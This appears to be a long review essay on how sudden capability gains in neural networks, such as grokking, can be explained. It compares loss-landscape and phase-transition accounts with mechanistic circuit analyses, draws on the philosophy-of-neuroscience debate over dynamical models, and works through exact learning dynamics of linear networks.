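# Pattern-level and mechanistic explanation of sudden capability gains in neural networks

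## The question and the terms it needs

Neural networks sometimes gain an ability suddenly. Performance on a task stays flat through a long stretch of training, or across a range of smaller models, and then rises steeply. Some researchers explain these gains by the overall course of training, or by the geometry of the error function that training minimizes, without examining the network's inner workings. Others look inside the trained network for the components that perform the new task, and doubt that anything less counts as an explanation.

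Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) report a small and much-studied example in *Grokking*. They trained a network on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again. The network received half of the table's 9,312 entries, with each number written as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the data marked 5 as the number after 4. Within 1,000 training steps it answered nearly all of these entries correctly. On the other half it did little better than guessing, which is right about one time in 97, until around step 100,000, and its accuracy came close to perfect only near step one million. Power and colleagues used the name grokking for this long delay between fitting the training examples and performing well on unseen ones.

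*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) uses the shape of the loss, the error score that training reduces, to explain why the ability came so late and so steeply. The paper plots the loss against the overall size of the network's numerical settings. On the training examples, the loss is low at every size above a certain point, so the curve looks like an L. On unseen examples, it is low only around one intermediate size, so the curve looks like a U. A network whose settings start out too large therefore fits its training examples quickly, then drifts slowly down to the size at which it also handles new ones.

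Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain another late jump in accuracy with a circuit, a set of connected components that carries out an identifiable computation. They trained a network to add modulo 113 and worked out from its internals how it adds. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, combines two angles using trigonometric identities, and reads the sum off the result. The circuit grew gradually while accuracy on unseen sums stayed flat. That accuracy jumped later, while training was removing the answers the network had memorised.

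A pattern-level description explains a sudden capability gain by the overall shape of the loss or the course of training, without identifying the working parts of the trained network. The explanation based on the L- and U-shaped loss curves is of this kind. Nanda and colleagues describe a mechanism, meaning the parts of a trained network that together produce a behaviour, what those parts do and how they are organised.

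### Training, and three ways to plot a jump

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. Programmers specify the procedure that adjusts the parameters but not how the network should do its task, as a primer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The procedure is usually some version of gradient descent. It measures the loss on a batch of examples, works out which direction to move each parameter to lower that loss, moves every parameter a small step in that direction, and repeats. The steps are noisy because each batch is a random sample. Many procedures also shrink all the parameters slightly at every step, which is called weight decay.

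Researchers keep some examples out of training and use them as test data, because a network can fit its training data perfectly without learning anything general. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with addition modulo 5, where the training data are 1+2=3, 1+4=0 and 3+4=2. A lookup table and the rule of addition both reproduce all three sums, but the table has no answer for 2+4, while the rule gives 1. Training loss is zero for both, so it cannot distinguish them.

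Nanda and colleagues list three quantities along which new abilities appear: the number of training steps, the amount of training data, and the size of the model. A curve plotted against training steps follows one network as it changes. For the other two quantities, researchers train a separate network for each point on the curve and compare the trained networks, so a steep curve against model size does not show a sudden change in any one network.

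The axes also interact. Power and colleagues trained networks to combine permutations of five objects. When the training data covered 25 to 30 per cent of the table of combinations, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. An experimenter who stops every run at the same step will therefore see a sharp threshold in the amount of data, even though the time to generalise rises steadily as data is removed.

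CSET uses three-digit addition as its example of a sudden gain with model size. Language models, which are trained to predict the next word of a text, could barely do it below a certain scale and then improved suddenly. Yet their loss on ordinary text fell smoothly as they grew. Researchers disagree about how much of such a jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring.

### A ball on a changing surface

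Most pattern-level descriptions use terms from geometry. For a network with only two parameters, each pair of values can be pictured as a place on a map, with the loss as the height of the ground there. This surface is called the loss landscape. Real networks have thousands to trillions of parameters, but the same definition applies in that many dimensions. Gradient descent resembles a ball rolling downhill through a thick fluid, without building up speed.

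A critical point is a place where the slope is zero, such as the floor of a valley or a saddle. A saddle is shaped like a mountain pass, where the ground falls away in some directions and rises in others. The slope near a saddle is slight, so a ball that arrives there rolls very slowly, sometimes for most of the run, before it drops down the far side. A record of only the ball's height would show a long plateau and then a sudden drop, even though the ground had not changed.

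The ground can also change shape. A penalty on large parameters, usually weight decay, adds a slope towards the point where every parameter is zero. As the penalty grows, a valley some way from that point becomes shallower, until its floor meets the neighbouring pass and both disappear. A ball resting in the valley then rolls somewhere quite different, even if the last increase in the penalty was arbitrarily small. This is a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of a system's resting states as some condition varies smoothly. Adding training data also reshapes the ground, and enlarging the model replaces it with a surface of more dimensions.

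Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, worked this out for linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by fixed numbers and add the results. Below a critical strength of the penalty, a ridge separates a poor valley from a better one. From a random start, the network reached the better valley in about 10 passes through the data. When the experimenters started it in the poor valley, it stayed there for about 5,500 passes, until the noise of training happened to push it over the ridge. The experiment shows that trapping can produce a long delay and a sudden release, but it does not establish that ordinary runs get trapped, because the experimenters put the network in the poor valley deliberately.

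Training can move slowly past a saddle point, leave a minimum that has disappeared, or cross a barrier in the loss through a chance push from noise. All three can produce much the same accuracy curve. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the penalty, the noise or the starting point.

Physicists commonly use "mechanism" for any causal process. In that sense, the word fits both the L and U curves that Liu and colleagues call the "LU mechanism" and the escape over a ridge that Ersoy and Wiesner present as a mechanistic account of grokking. Neither account covers what any part of the network computes, so both are pattern-level descriptions by the definition above. They also go beyond behavioural study, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define as the study of inputs and outputs alone, with the network as a black box, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the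 internals of networks. A pattern-level description uses internal properties, such as the size of the parameters or the curvature of the loss around them, but it treats the parameters in bulk and does not assign functions to particular parts of the network.

For Zhao, a mechanistic explanation must identify particular components or features, show how they fit together, and predict behaviour on new examples. It must also survive intervention, meaning that editing a part changes the behaviour as the explanation predicts. Nanda and colleagues made such edits to a network that relied on a handful of frequencies, the rates at which its sines and cosines repeat. Deleting those frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while deleting the other 95 per cent improved performance slightly.

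### Two senses of "phase transition"

Papers on sudden gains often call them phase transitions, a term with a fairly strict meaning in physics. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, describe a phase transition as an abrupt change in the large-scale behaviour of a system with very many interacting parts, and their example is boiling water. To locate such a change, physicists look for an order parameter, a measured quantity that distinguishes the state before the transition from the state after it. Density works for boiling water because it jumps at the boiling point. For the ball, any coordinate that distinguishes one valley from the other would work.

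Size matters to the strict sense of a transition because every such curve is smooth in a finite system if examined closely enough. According to Zhao, a change is a transition if it becomes sharp in an appropriate limit, usually as the system grows without bound. One steep curve from one network therefore can't show whether a transition has occurred. Investigators need to compare systems of increasing size to see whether the change becomes sharper or stays rounded.

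The loose sense drops this requirement. Arnold and colleagues explicitly adopt a more general definition, under which a transition is any sudden shift in a system's qualitative behaviour as some controlling quantity varies. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes how the physics terms were adapted, with training time, learning rate or model scale standing in for temperature, while accuracy on new data may stand in for magnetisation. The loose sense is useful for finding places that deserve a closer look, but it also covers shifts that have little in common with boiling. For example, when Arnold and colleagues asked a language model whether a given number was larger than 42, its answers shifted sharply as the number passed 42. In another family of models, the output changed between the prompts "2020" and "2021", probably because the software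 that cuts text into units for those models keeps 2020 whole and splits 2021 in two.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested whether grokking is a phase transition in the strict sense. They used the modulus in modular addition as the system size and trained the same small network on a range of primes up to 397, with 50 random starts for each condition. They argue that test accuracy is unsuitable as an order parameter because it depends only on the final answers, not on how the network represents the numbers. Instead, they measured how much of the variation in the network's internal activity is concentrated in its five strongest directions. As the prime grew, the change from diffuse to concentrated activity became sharper and settled near a common point, where the training data contained about two-fifths of the addition table. The fluctuations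 between runs also kept growing with the prime, whereas they would level off if the change were merely a smooth one.

This is better evidence than a steep curve, but it has limits. The network stayed the same size throughout, so the series cannot continue indefinitely, and the only rival hypothesis was a simple formula for levelling off. More important here, Bi and colleagues measured the network after training had settled and varied the share of the table it saw, so their transition occurs as the amount of data changes. The jump that made grokking famous occurs late in a single training run, and a strict transition in the amount of data does not imply that this jump is also strict.

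### Three questions inside one "why"

Someone who asks why an ability appeared suddenly may want to know why the gain was abrupt, why it came when it did, or what the network learned to do and how it does it. Much of the disagreement over explanation comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three.

Liu and colleagues' account is strongest on timing. If weight decay shrinks the parameters at a steady rate γ, from a starting size w₀ to the size w₁ at which the network generalises, this takes about ln(w₀/w₁)/γ steps, so halving the weight decay should double the delay. In a small test network, the time to succeed on test data did vary inversely with weight decay, while the time to fit the training data did not depend on it. By starting networks with oversized parameters and giving them little data, Liu and colleagues also produced delayed generalisation in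 recognising handwritten digits, judging the sentiment of film reviews and predicting a property of molecules. The account cannot identify which computation a given network has learned, because it applies equally to all these networks, which can hardly have learned the same one.

The formula cannot even predict the timing of the jump in the division run, because Power and colleagues used no weight decay there, so there is no γ to put into it. Liu and colleagues allow that the training procedure may itself tend to shrink the weights, and they saw a late gain without weight decay in their molecule network. But until someone measures that tendency independently, it can explain the timing of a jump only after the fact.

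The circuit for modular addition, by contrast, explains in detail what the network gained, but not when. As Zhao points out, the existence of a compact solution does not prove that gradient descent must find it quickly. Stronger weight decay and more training data often shorten the delay, and neither is part of the circuit. The circuit also formed gradually, which at first makes the abrupt gain more puzzling. To explain the steep rise, Nanda and colleagues also had to invoke the late removal of the memorised answers under weight decay. Barez and colleagues conclude more generally that a network's behaviour and internals need not change at the same time or equally sharply.

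Why a gain is abrupt is also a separate question from when it happens. In the linear networks of Ersoy and Wiesner, the release is sudden because the network must cross a ridge. The wait before it crosses depends on the noise, and the logarithm of the average wait rises in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate, which sets the length of each training step. An experimenter can therefore change the wait many times over without changing the reason for the suddenness.

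### Why it matters, and which cases follow

Developers commit money and computing power to a large training run before they can test the resulting model, so they would like to know beforehand which abilities may appear. Established formulas forecast a larger model's average loss fairly well, but not its individual abilities. CSET gives the example of a model that at some scale suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities. Barez and colleagues add that if a little more training can bring a new ability, tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one. The three questions serve different needs here. Developers can use a date to decide when to test, but they need some knowledge of what the model is gaining to decide what to test for.

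The cases ahead differ mainly in how much researchers know about the mechanism, so comparing them shows how far a pattern-level description can go alone. A debate in neuroscience over mathematical models of neurons comes first because it supplies four tests for whether a model explains a phenomenon. Linear networks learn in sudden steps although they contain no circuit. Researchers know the circuit for modular addition almost completely. The toy model of superposition, a tiny network that has to store more features than it has dimensions, is simple enough for researchers to compare the geometry of its loss with the arrangement of its parameters. Language models gain a copying ability together with a circuit called induction heads, which researchers understand well in small models but only partly in large ones. Many abilities that appear as models get larger have no known mechanism. Catastrophe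 theory, a mathematics of bifurcations that became fashionable in the 1970s, is an older example of people applying the geometry of sudden change to systems whose parts they did not know.

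## Must an explanation name the mechanism? The debate over models of neurons

Philosophers of neuroscience have long argued over whether a model can explain what a brain does without describing the parts that do it. Mechanists hold that it cannot. Their opponents defend dynamical models, which are equations for how a few overall quantities of a system change over time. Many pattern-level descriptions of training use the same mathematics of valleys and bifurcations, and much of the argument therefore applies to them too.

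### Two fingers and one equation

A simple experiment on finger movement kept coming up in the dispute. People can steadily wag both index fingers from side to side in two ways. In the in-phase pattern, the fingers mirror each other, moving inward together and then outward. In the anti-phase pattern, they move in parallel, like windscreen wipers. The psychologist Scott Kelso asked people to keep time with a metronome and then raised its speed. As Povich recounts in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, participants who began in anti-phase switched involuntarily to in-phase once the speed passed a critical value, beyond which only in-phase movement was possible.

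Haken, Kelso and Bunz published a model of this switch in 1985. Its single variable, φ, is the phase difference between the fingers, which is 0° for in-phase movement and 180° for anti-phase. The model assigns a height, called the potential, to every value of φ:

V(φ) = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ

The phase difference then moves downhill, at a rate equal to the slope:

dφ/dt = −dV/dφ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

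This is again the ball rolling through thick fluid, now on a one-dimensional landscape. The numbers a and b are positive, and the ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up.

The curvature of V shows which patterns are stable. At 0° it equals a + 4b, which is always positive, so there is always a valley at in-phase movement. At 180° it equals 4b − a, which is positive only while b/a is above 1/4, so at low speeds there is a second valley at anti-phase movement, with a ridge on each side. As the speed rises, the ridges move toward this valley, and at b/a = 1/4 they meet there and turn it into a hilltop. This bifurcation makes fingers that were moving in parallel switch abruptly to in-phase movement, even though the speed has changed smoothly.

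Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, points out that the model also implies hysteresis, meaning that the outcome depends on whether the speed is rising or falling. A person who has switched to in-phase movement and then slows down should stay in-phase, because the in-phase valley never went away. Fingers knocked out of rhythm should return to a stable pattern within a predictable time. A small disturbance near anti-phase movement dies away at the rate 4b − a, so recovery should slow as the speed approaches the critical value.

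All the quantities in the equation describe the fingers' visible movement, and none stands for a muscle, nerve or brain region.

### The case for calling it an explanation

Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, hold that a model explains a phenomenon if it accurately describes the phenomenon and correctly predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. They consider leaving out detail a strength because it lets one equation cover systems built from quite different parts.

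Chemero and Silberstein's main example is an experiment by Oullier and colleagues, who seated two people opposite each other and asked them to move their fingers up and down at a comfortable rate. With their eyes closed, the two people moved out of step. When they opened their eyes, they spontaneously fell into step, and when they closed them again, they drifted out of step. A full causal account would trace the light from one person's finger to the other's retina, and from there through the brain to the muscles. The dynamical account needs one parameter, which records whether the eyes are open. Chemero and Silberstein consider this simplicity the hallmark of a good dynamical explanation.

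Stepp, Chemero and Turvey (2011), quoted by Ross (2015) in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, similarly argue that dynamical explanations show that a phenomenon could have been predicted from local conditions and some law-like general principles. This is close to the covering-law theory, under which scientists explain an event by deducing it from a law of nature and starting conditions, as when they derive the moon's path from Newton's laws. Walmsley (2008), in *Explanation in Dynamical Cognitive Science*, interprets the finger model this way.

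### The mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011) set a stricter standard in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components of the mechanism, or to their activities, properties or organisation, and the mathematical dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the components. In another paper, which Ross quotes, Kaplan accepts a partial match, requiring only that at least one variable correspond to an identifiable part.

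The firing of a neuron illustrates the requirement. A neuron's membrane contains ion channels, pores that let particular charged atoms through. When the neuron receives a strong enough signal, its sodium channels open and sodium rushes in, raising the voltage across the membrane. Potassium channels then open and potassium rushes out, lowering the voltage again. A model with variables for the opening of these channels satisfies the requirement. The finger model does not, because the phase difference is the behaviour to be explained and the speed of movement is not a component of the mechanism.

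Kaplan and Craver hold that a model without such a mapping only redescribes or predicts the phenomenon. They argue that prediction is not explanation by drawing on old counterexamples to the covering-law theory, which Nolen (2013) sets out in *In Defense of Dynamical Explanation*. A barometer reading predicts a storm but does not explain it. The length of a flagpole's shadow, together with the angle of the sun, predicts the pole's height, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. Craver (2006), in *When Mechanistic Models Explain*, adds that Ptolemy's models reproduce the paths of the planets through the night sky without explaining them.

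The barometer is a poor analogy for the finger model, though. Pushing a barometer's needle doesn't bring on a storm, but speeding up the metronome does bring on the switch. The model's control parameter tracks a real cause, and the model correctly describes what happens when that cause changes. Nolen instead objects that everyday correlations differ greatly from scientific models that researchers fit to one set of data and then find to be accurate on another. That objection is weaker, because a barometer also predicts correctly on days when it hasn't been tested before.

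A more serious problem for the finger model is that it does not show when its equation applies. Craver, whom Zednik quotes, grants that a summary of a phenomenon can answer some questions about what would happen if things were different, but he argues that an explanation should also show why the relations in the summary hold, and so when they would fail. The finger equation works because moving fingers behave as coupled oscillators, two rhythmic systems that influence each other. Zednik notes that the equation cannot be used to determine whether a new system also behaves this way, whereas a description of the nerves and muscles probably could. The equation also does not explain why b/a should fall as the fingers speed up, an assumption on which the switch depends.

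Kaplan and Craver also claim that an explanation improves as it includes more of the relevant details of the mechanism, because it can then answer a wider range of questions. Ross's counterexample challenges both this claim and the mapping requirement.

### Different neurons, one kind of firing

In 1948 the physiologist Alan Hodgkin injected electric current into single crab neurons and found three kinds of response. Class I neurons begin firing at a very low rate when the current is weak, and the rate climbs smoothly as the current grows. Class II neurons start firing at a higher current and at a substantial rate, which then rises very little. Class III neurons do not sustain firing.

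Biologists have since found class I behaviour in crustacean motor neurons, rat hippocampal neurons and most neurons of the mammalian cortex. These cells differ greatly in their ion channels. There are more than 100 molecularly distinct potassium channels alone, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen types of ion channel, at densities that vary along its membrane. Ross asks why cells built so differently should all fire in the same way. A description of one cell's channels, however detailed, does not answer this, because other cells that fire the same way have different channels.

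Ross defends an answer that comes from a reduction in two stages. Modellers first sort the variables in a detailed model of a neuron by how fast they change and how they affect the voltage. Some help to start a spike, and others help the cell recover from one. The variables that start a spike change so quickly that modellers can replace them with the values they are about to reach. This leaves two variables, the voltage and the recovery. Every model of a class I neuron reduced in this way goes from rest to firing through the same bifurcation, called a saddle-node on an invariant circle.

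The second stage is a theorem that Ermentrout and Kopell proved in 1986. It states that a continuous change of variables turns any model in a broad family with this bifurcation into a single equation, known as the canonical model:

θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ) r

Here θ is a position on a circle, and each full turn represents one spike. The parameter r represents the input current relative to the level at which firing starts.

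Class I behaviour follows from this equation. When r is negative, θ′ is zero at two points on the circle: the resting state, to which θ returns after a small disturbance, and the threshold. A push beyond the threshold sends θ once round the circle, which is a single spike. As r rises towards zero, the two points move together, and at zero they merge and vanish. When r is positive, θ keeps going round the circle, so the neuron fires repeatedly. θ still moves very slowly past where the two points were, and a full turn takes a time of π/√r in the model's units. The firing rate is therefore √r/π, which rises smoothly from zero as the current increases.

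According to Ross, the canonical model fails the mapping requirement even in its weakest form. The variable θ is the whole cell's stage in its firing cycle, and r is an external input, so neither corresponds to a part of the neuron. Adding detail would also make the explanation worse. A model that specified the channels of a rat neuron would no longer apply to a crab neuron, and the aim was to explain what the two have in common.

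Kaplan and Craver anticipated the appeal to shared patterns, writing in a passage Ross quotes that finding a similar pattern in other systems merely shows that "many other similar phenomena require explanations as well". This is a fair reply to someone who only lists the systems an equation fits, and defenders of the finger model often do little more than that when they point to animal gaits, speech and pairs of people. Ross does more than list systems. She concedes that the canonical equation by itself could count as mere description, and locates the explanation in the reduction, which shows why the differences between the cells don't affect how they fire.

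The reduction still depends on mechanistic knowledge, even though that knowledge does not appear in the final equation. Modellers must know roughly what the channels do to sort the variables into fast and slow, or into those that start a spike and those that end it. The theorem is also about models, so its conclusion extends to real cells only as far as the detailed models describe those cells well. And it holds close to the onset of firing, so the square-root rule need not apply to a neuron driven by a strong current.

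### Minimal models

Ross takes the general form of her argument from the philosopher Robert Batterman, who distinguishes two kinds of "why" question. The first is why something happens in a particular system, such as why this rat neuron fires as it does. The second is why the same thing happens across many systems with different parts. Mechanists have a good method for answering the first kind, but Batterman argues that answering the second requires a reason to ignore the parts.

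Physicists can find such reasons with a technique called renormalisation. They imagine a space in which every point is a possible system, and apply an operation that removes some fine detail while preserving the large-scale behaviour. Each application moves a system to a new point. Some systems that begin far apart end up at the same fixed point, where further applications change nothing, and these systems form a universality class. The shared fixed point explains why they behave alike, because the operation has removed all the details that distinguished them.

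A minimal model is a very simple member of such a class. Batterman and Rice argued in 2014 that scientists can use one to explain the behaviour of real systems it hardly resembles. Showing that the model and the real systems belong to the same class justifies this use. Ross treats the canonical model as a minimal model for class I neurons, with Ermentrout and Kopell's theorem in the role of renormalisation. In *Minimal Models and Canonical Neural Computations*, Chirimuuta (2014) also draws on computational neuroscience to challenge the mapping requirement.

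Liu and colleagues applied the same pair of loss curves to networks trained on very different tasks, which shows how widespread the pattern is. A minimal-model explanation would also have to show why the differences between those networks are irrelevant to the delay, which their work does not yet do.

### Dynamics as a description of mechanisms

Mechanists can accept dynamical models. Many regard differential equations as a language that scientists can use to summarise behaviour or to describe how the parts of a mechanism interact over time. On this view, a dynamical model explains something when it describes those interactions.

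Zednik supports this with a simulated agent built by the cognitive scientist Randall Beer. The agent has a network of 14 artificial neurons and an eye made of seven rays. It moves sideways as circles and diamonds fall towards it, and has evolved to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. The best agent scans each object by moving back and forth beneath it. Beer analysed how the object's position affects the agent's motion and how that motion changes the object's position in the agent's field of view. He traced the scanning to the interplay between these two effects and a lag in the network, which makes the agent overshoot. Zednik regards this analysis as a description of a mechanism with components in the brain, body and environment, even though Beer wrote it entirely in the language of dynamics.

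Philosophers disagree about how broadly this reply applies. Nolen argues that a model can be about a mechanism without being a mechanistic model, since it may represent the mechanism as something else. Povich favours the broader view that a model explains mechanistically if it provides information about the relevant mechanism, in any form. He also reports the philosopher Eric Hochstein's objection that this view makes the mechanists' thesis trivial, because the brain is a collection of mechanisms and any accurate model of it would qualify. The objection is even stronger for artificial networks. The overall size of a network's parameters provides some information about its mechanism, but a researcher who knows only that size knows almost nothing about how the network adds two numbers.

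Povich also distinguishes two kinds of incomplete description. A mechanism schema is abstract, and ideally it leaves out only what is irrelevant to that type of mechanism. A mechanism sketch has gaps where relevant parts should be. Given this distinction, mechanists can accept much of what Ross says. Kaplan and Craver praise only relevant detail, and the subtypes of potassium channel are not relevant to what all class I neurons share. A narrower disagreement remains, since even a schema has to depict some parts of the mechanism and the canonical model depicts none.

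Chemero and Silberstein argue that scientists can usefully study the same system through both mechanisms and equations, and they see no reason in advance to treat either kind of explanation as more fundamental. But they doubt that a mechanism will always be available. Mechanists explain a system by dividing it into parts with distinct functions, and this division may fail if the parts influence one another so strongly that none can be characterised separately. Chemero and Silberstein leave open whether the brain is such a system.

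### Four tests

The debate yields four tests for a proposed explanation: whether it maps onto real parts, whether it correctly states what an intervention would change, whether it succeeds on new cases, and whether it shows why the details it omits do not matter.

| Test | Barometer and storm | Finger model | Canonical model of class I neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | No | No: it describes only the overall movement | No: it describes the stage of firing and the input |
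| Intervention | No: moving the needle has no effect on the weather | For speed, but not for nerves or muscles | For input current, but not for individual channels |
| New cases | Yes | Yes, including pairs of people | Yes, for neurons with the same bifurcation |
| Irrelevance of details | No | Not from the equation alone | Yes, close to the onset of firing |

Kaplan and Craver treat mapping as a condition that every explanation in neuroscience must meet. Ross denies this, although she agrees that an explanatory model must bear some relation to the real system. Chemero and Silberstein do not require a mapping.

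Intervention is the most widely supported test of an explanation. According to Povich, mechanists and many of their critics agree that an explanation should show what would have happened if things had been different, and should help people control the phenomenon. They disagree about which interventions matter. The finger model lets an experimenter adjust only the speed. A description of the nerves would offer many more things to adjust, including some that might eliminate the switch. Explanations can therefore pass this test to different degrees, and a description that names the parts will usually pass it more fully.

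Chemero and Silberstein come close to holding that a model explains a phenomenon if it predicts new cases and gives correct answers about what would happen under different conditions. Mechanists value success on new cases but think a model can have it without explaining anything. The barometer supports their view, since its readings predict storms without explaining them.

Ross and Batterman put the most weight on showing that omitted details do not matter. Mechanists also want a schema to omit only irrelevant details, but they rarely ask for proof that it does. Without that proof, a reader cannot easily tell a schema from a sketch.

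### From neurons to neural networks

Philosophers who write about artificial networks have mostly sided with the mechanists. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) distinguish mechanistic explanation from redescription and from subsumption under a law. They argue that writing out a language model in full as a single mathematical function would not give a genuine explanation of how it behaves in a given context. Saying that the model "just" multiplies matrices or predicts the next word also fails to explain its behavior, because this is true of every language model, whatever it can or cannot do.

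Millière and Buckner rely heavily on the test of intervention. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, although the pond does not use it.

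Researchers find out what information a network uses by changing its internal activity and observing the result. In one method, activation patching, they run the model on "The capital of France is" and store its internal activity. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", which normally produces "Berlin", but replace one component's activity with that component's stored activity from the first run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the component carries information the model uses to answer. Repeating this for many components can identify a candidate circuit.

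Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field's explanations more strictly. Such an explanation must concern the network itself rather than a larger product built around it, refer to entities that exist inside the network, trace a continuous causal chain from input to output, and be falsifiable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish explanations that are faithful only in producing the same outputs as the network from those whose intermediate steps also match its activity layer by layer. They require the second kind of faithfulness, which is in effect a demanding version of the mapping test.

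Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the definition to one account of grokking. Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that training eventually favours the generalising circuit because it is more efficient than the memorising one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that this explanation does not refer to real entities in the network, because it relies on a hypothesised measure of efficiency, but they say such explanations can still provide useful rules of thumb for prediction.

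Their definition sets the boundary of a research field, but it does not rule out explanations from outside that field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list explanation by general law as another kind, and they say that work outside the field can be useful. They also accept that the best explanation depends on its intended use. Someone who must guarantee the safety of a critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. They acknowledge that the whole project rests on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn.

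The mechanists' arguments also apply more directly to an ability than to its sudden arrival. Povich distinguishes explaining an event by its causes from explaining a capacity by the parts that sustain it. The circuit for modular addition explains a capacity, but the jump in accuracy is an event. A mechanist who wants to know why the jump occurred can therefore reasonably ask how training caused it.

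Another difference between artificial networks and brains changes how the tests apply. Neuroscientists have only approximate equations for a neuron, which they have to infer from measurements. Researchers know exactly which equations update a network's parameters, because programmers wrote them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers also know every parameter, can repeat an experiment perfectly, and can alter the network at any point as precisely as they like. Researchers still do not understand how most networks do what they do.

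Exact knowledge of this kind makes a loose version of the mapping test too easy to pass. Any average over the parameters corresponds to something real in the network, so the test is informative only if it requires parts with identifiable functions. The same knowledge makes the test of omitted details easier to apply. Ross had to start from imperfect models of cells, but theorists of training can derive a simpler description from the true equations, as researchers in learning mechanics try to do. They can also check that description by retraining the network with one supposedly irrelevant detail changed. The enthusiasts who applied catastrophe theory to societies and animal behaviour in the 1970s had no such equations.

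## Linear networks: sudden learning with no circuit to find

Theorists have solved the equations of training most fully for linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Any stack of such layers is equivalent to a single multiplication, so adding layers doesn't expand what the network can compute, but it does change how the network learns. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) shows that when a linear network with a hidden layer is trained, its error plateaus for long periods and then drops rapidly, and it derives when each drop occurs. This solution is the best case for explaining a sudden gain by training dynamics alone.

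### One connection, one equation

The smallest example has one input x, one hidden neuron and one output. If the two weights are a and b, the network outputs abx. Suppose the correct output is sx and the inputs have an average square of 1. The loss is then ½(s − ab)², and the network has learned the task when ab equals s.

Gradient descent with small steps changes the weights at these rates:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

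τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here τ, the unit of time, is one divided by the learning rate. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the error s − ab times the other weight, so while both weights are tiny, they change slowly even when the error is large.

Now let u stand for the product ab, which measures how much of the task the network has learned. The product rule gives τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). Training leaves the difference a² − b² unchanged, so weights that start equal stay equal, and a² + b² is then 2u. This leaves one equation:

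τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

From a starting value u₀, its solution is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

This is an S-shaped curve. While u is small, it grows at a rate proportional to its size, doubling about every 0.35τ when s is 1. The doubling from 0.001 to 0.002 takes nearly as long as the doubling from 0.1 to 0.2, but only the second noticeably lowers the loss. As u approaches s, the shrinking error slows the growth again.

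The network reaches half strength at time (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1), which is about 3.45τ when s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes (τ/2s) ln 81, or about 2.2τ. A smaller starting value delays the rise but does not slow it, because u₀ does not appear in the second formula. With u₀ = 0.000001, the half-way point moves to about 6.9τ and the rise still takes 2.2τ.

A network with a single weight w and no hidden layer follows τ dw/dt = s − w, so it learns fastest at the very beginning. With s = 1, it takes about 2.2τ to go from 10 to 90 per cent, the same as the network with a hidden layer. The hidden layer adds a delay before the rise without making the rise faster, and this delay makes the rise look sudden.

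With two layers of weights, the wait is only modestly longer than the rise. Even from a start of 0.000001, the network takes 5.8τ to reach 10 per cent and then 2.2τ to rise. For the wait to be ten times as long as the rise, the start would have to be about 10⁻²⁰. The difference is much larger with more layers. For three layers of weights, Saxe and colleagues' general equation becomes τ du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(s − u), and from the same start the wait is about 98τ and the rise about 2τ.

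### From one step to a staircase

Real tasks have many inputs and outputs. Saxe and colleagues handle them by using singular value decomposition to split the table of input-output correlations into independent patterns, or modes. Each mode links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its singular value s is the strength of that link. If the inputs are uncorrelated with one another and the modes start out using separate directions in the hidden layer, each mode follows the equation above with its own s, unaffected by the others.

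The network learns strong modes first, because the time to learn a mode is roughly inversely proportional to its strength s. The table gives the learning times for modes of strength 4, 2 and 1, each starting at 0.000001.

| Strength of mode | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% | Share of the initial loss it removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6τ | 1.9τ | 2.2τ | 76% |
| 2 | 3.1τ | 3.6τ | 4.2τ | 19% |
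| 1 | 5.8τ | 6.9τ | 8.0τ | 5% |

The loss falls in three steps with flat stretches between them. If the three strengths were equal, the steps would merge into one. A linear network without a hidden layer would learn all three modes at the same rate whatever their strengths, so the hidden layer causes both the flat stretches and the order in which the modes are learned.

Saxe and colleagues tested the solution on 32 items with 1,000 features each. The items inherited their features down a five-level branching tree, with a one-in-ten chance that a feature would flip at each branching. The solution closely matched the learning curves of linear networks that started from small random weights, although it assumes a more orderly start. It also matched a nonlinear network, whose hidden neurons apply an S-shaped function called tanh, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this match probably depends on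 the task. Psychologists had used data of this kind to model how young children learn categories. According to the review chapter *Neural networks* (2023), deep linear networks reproduce the main qualitative features of this learning, including that broad distinctions are learned before finer ones.

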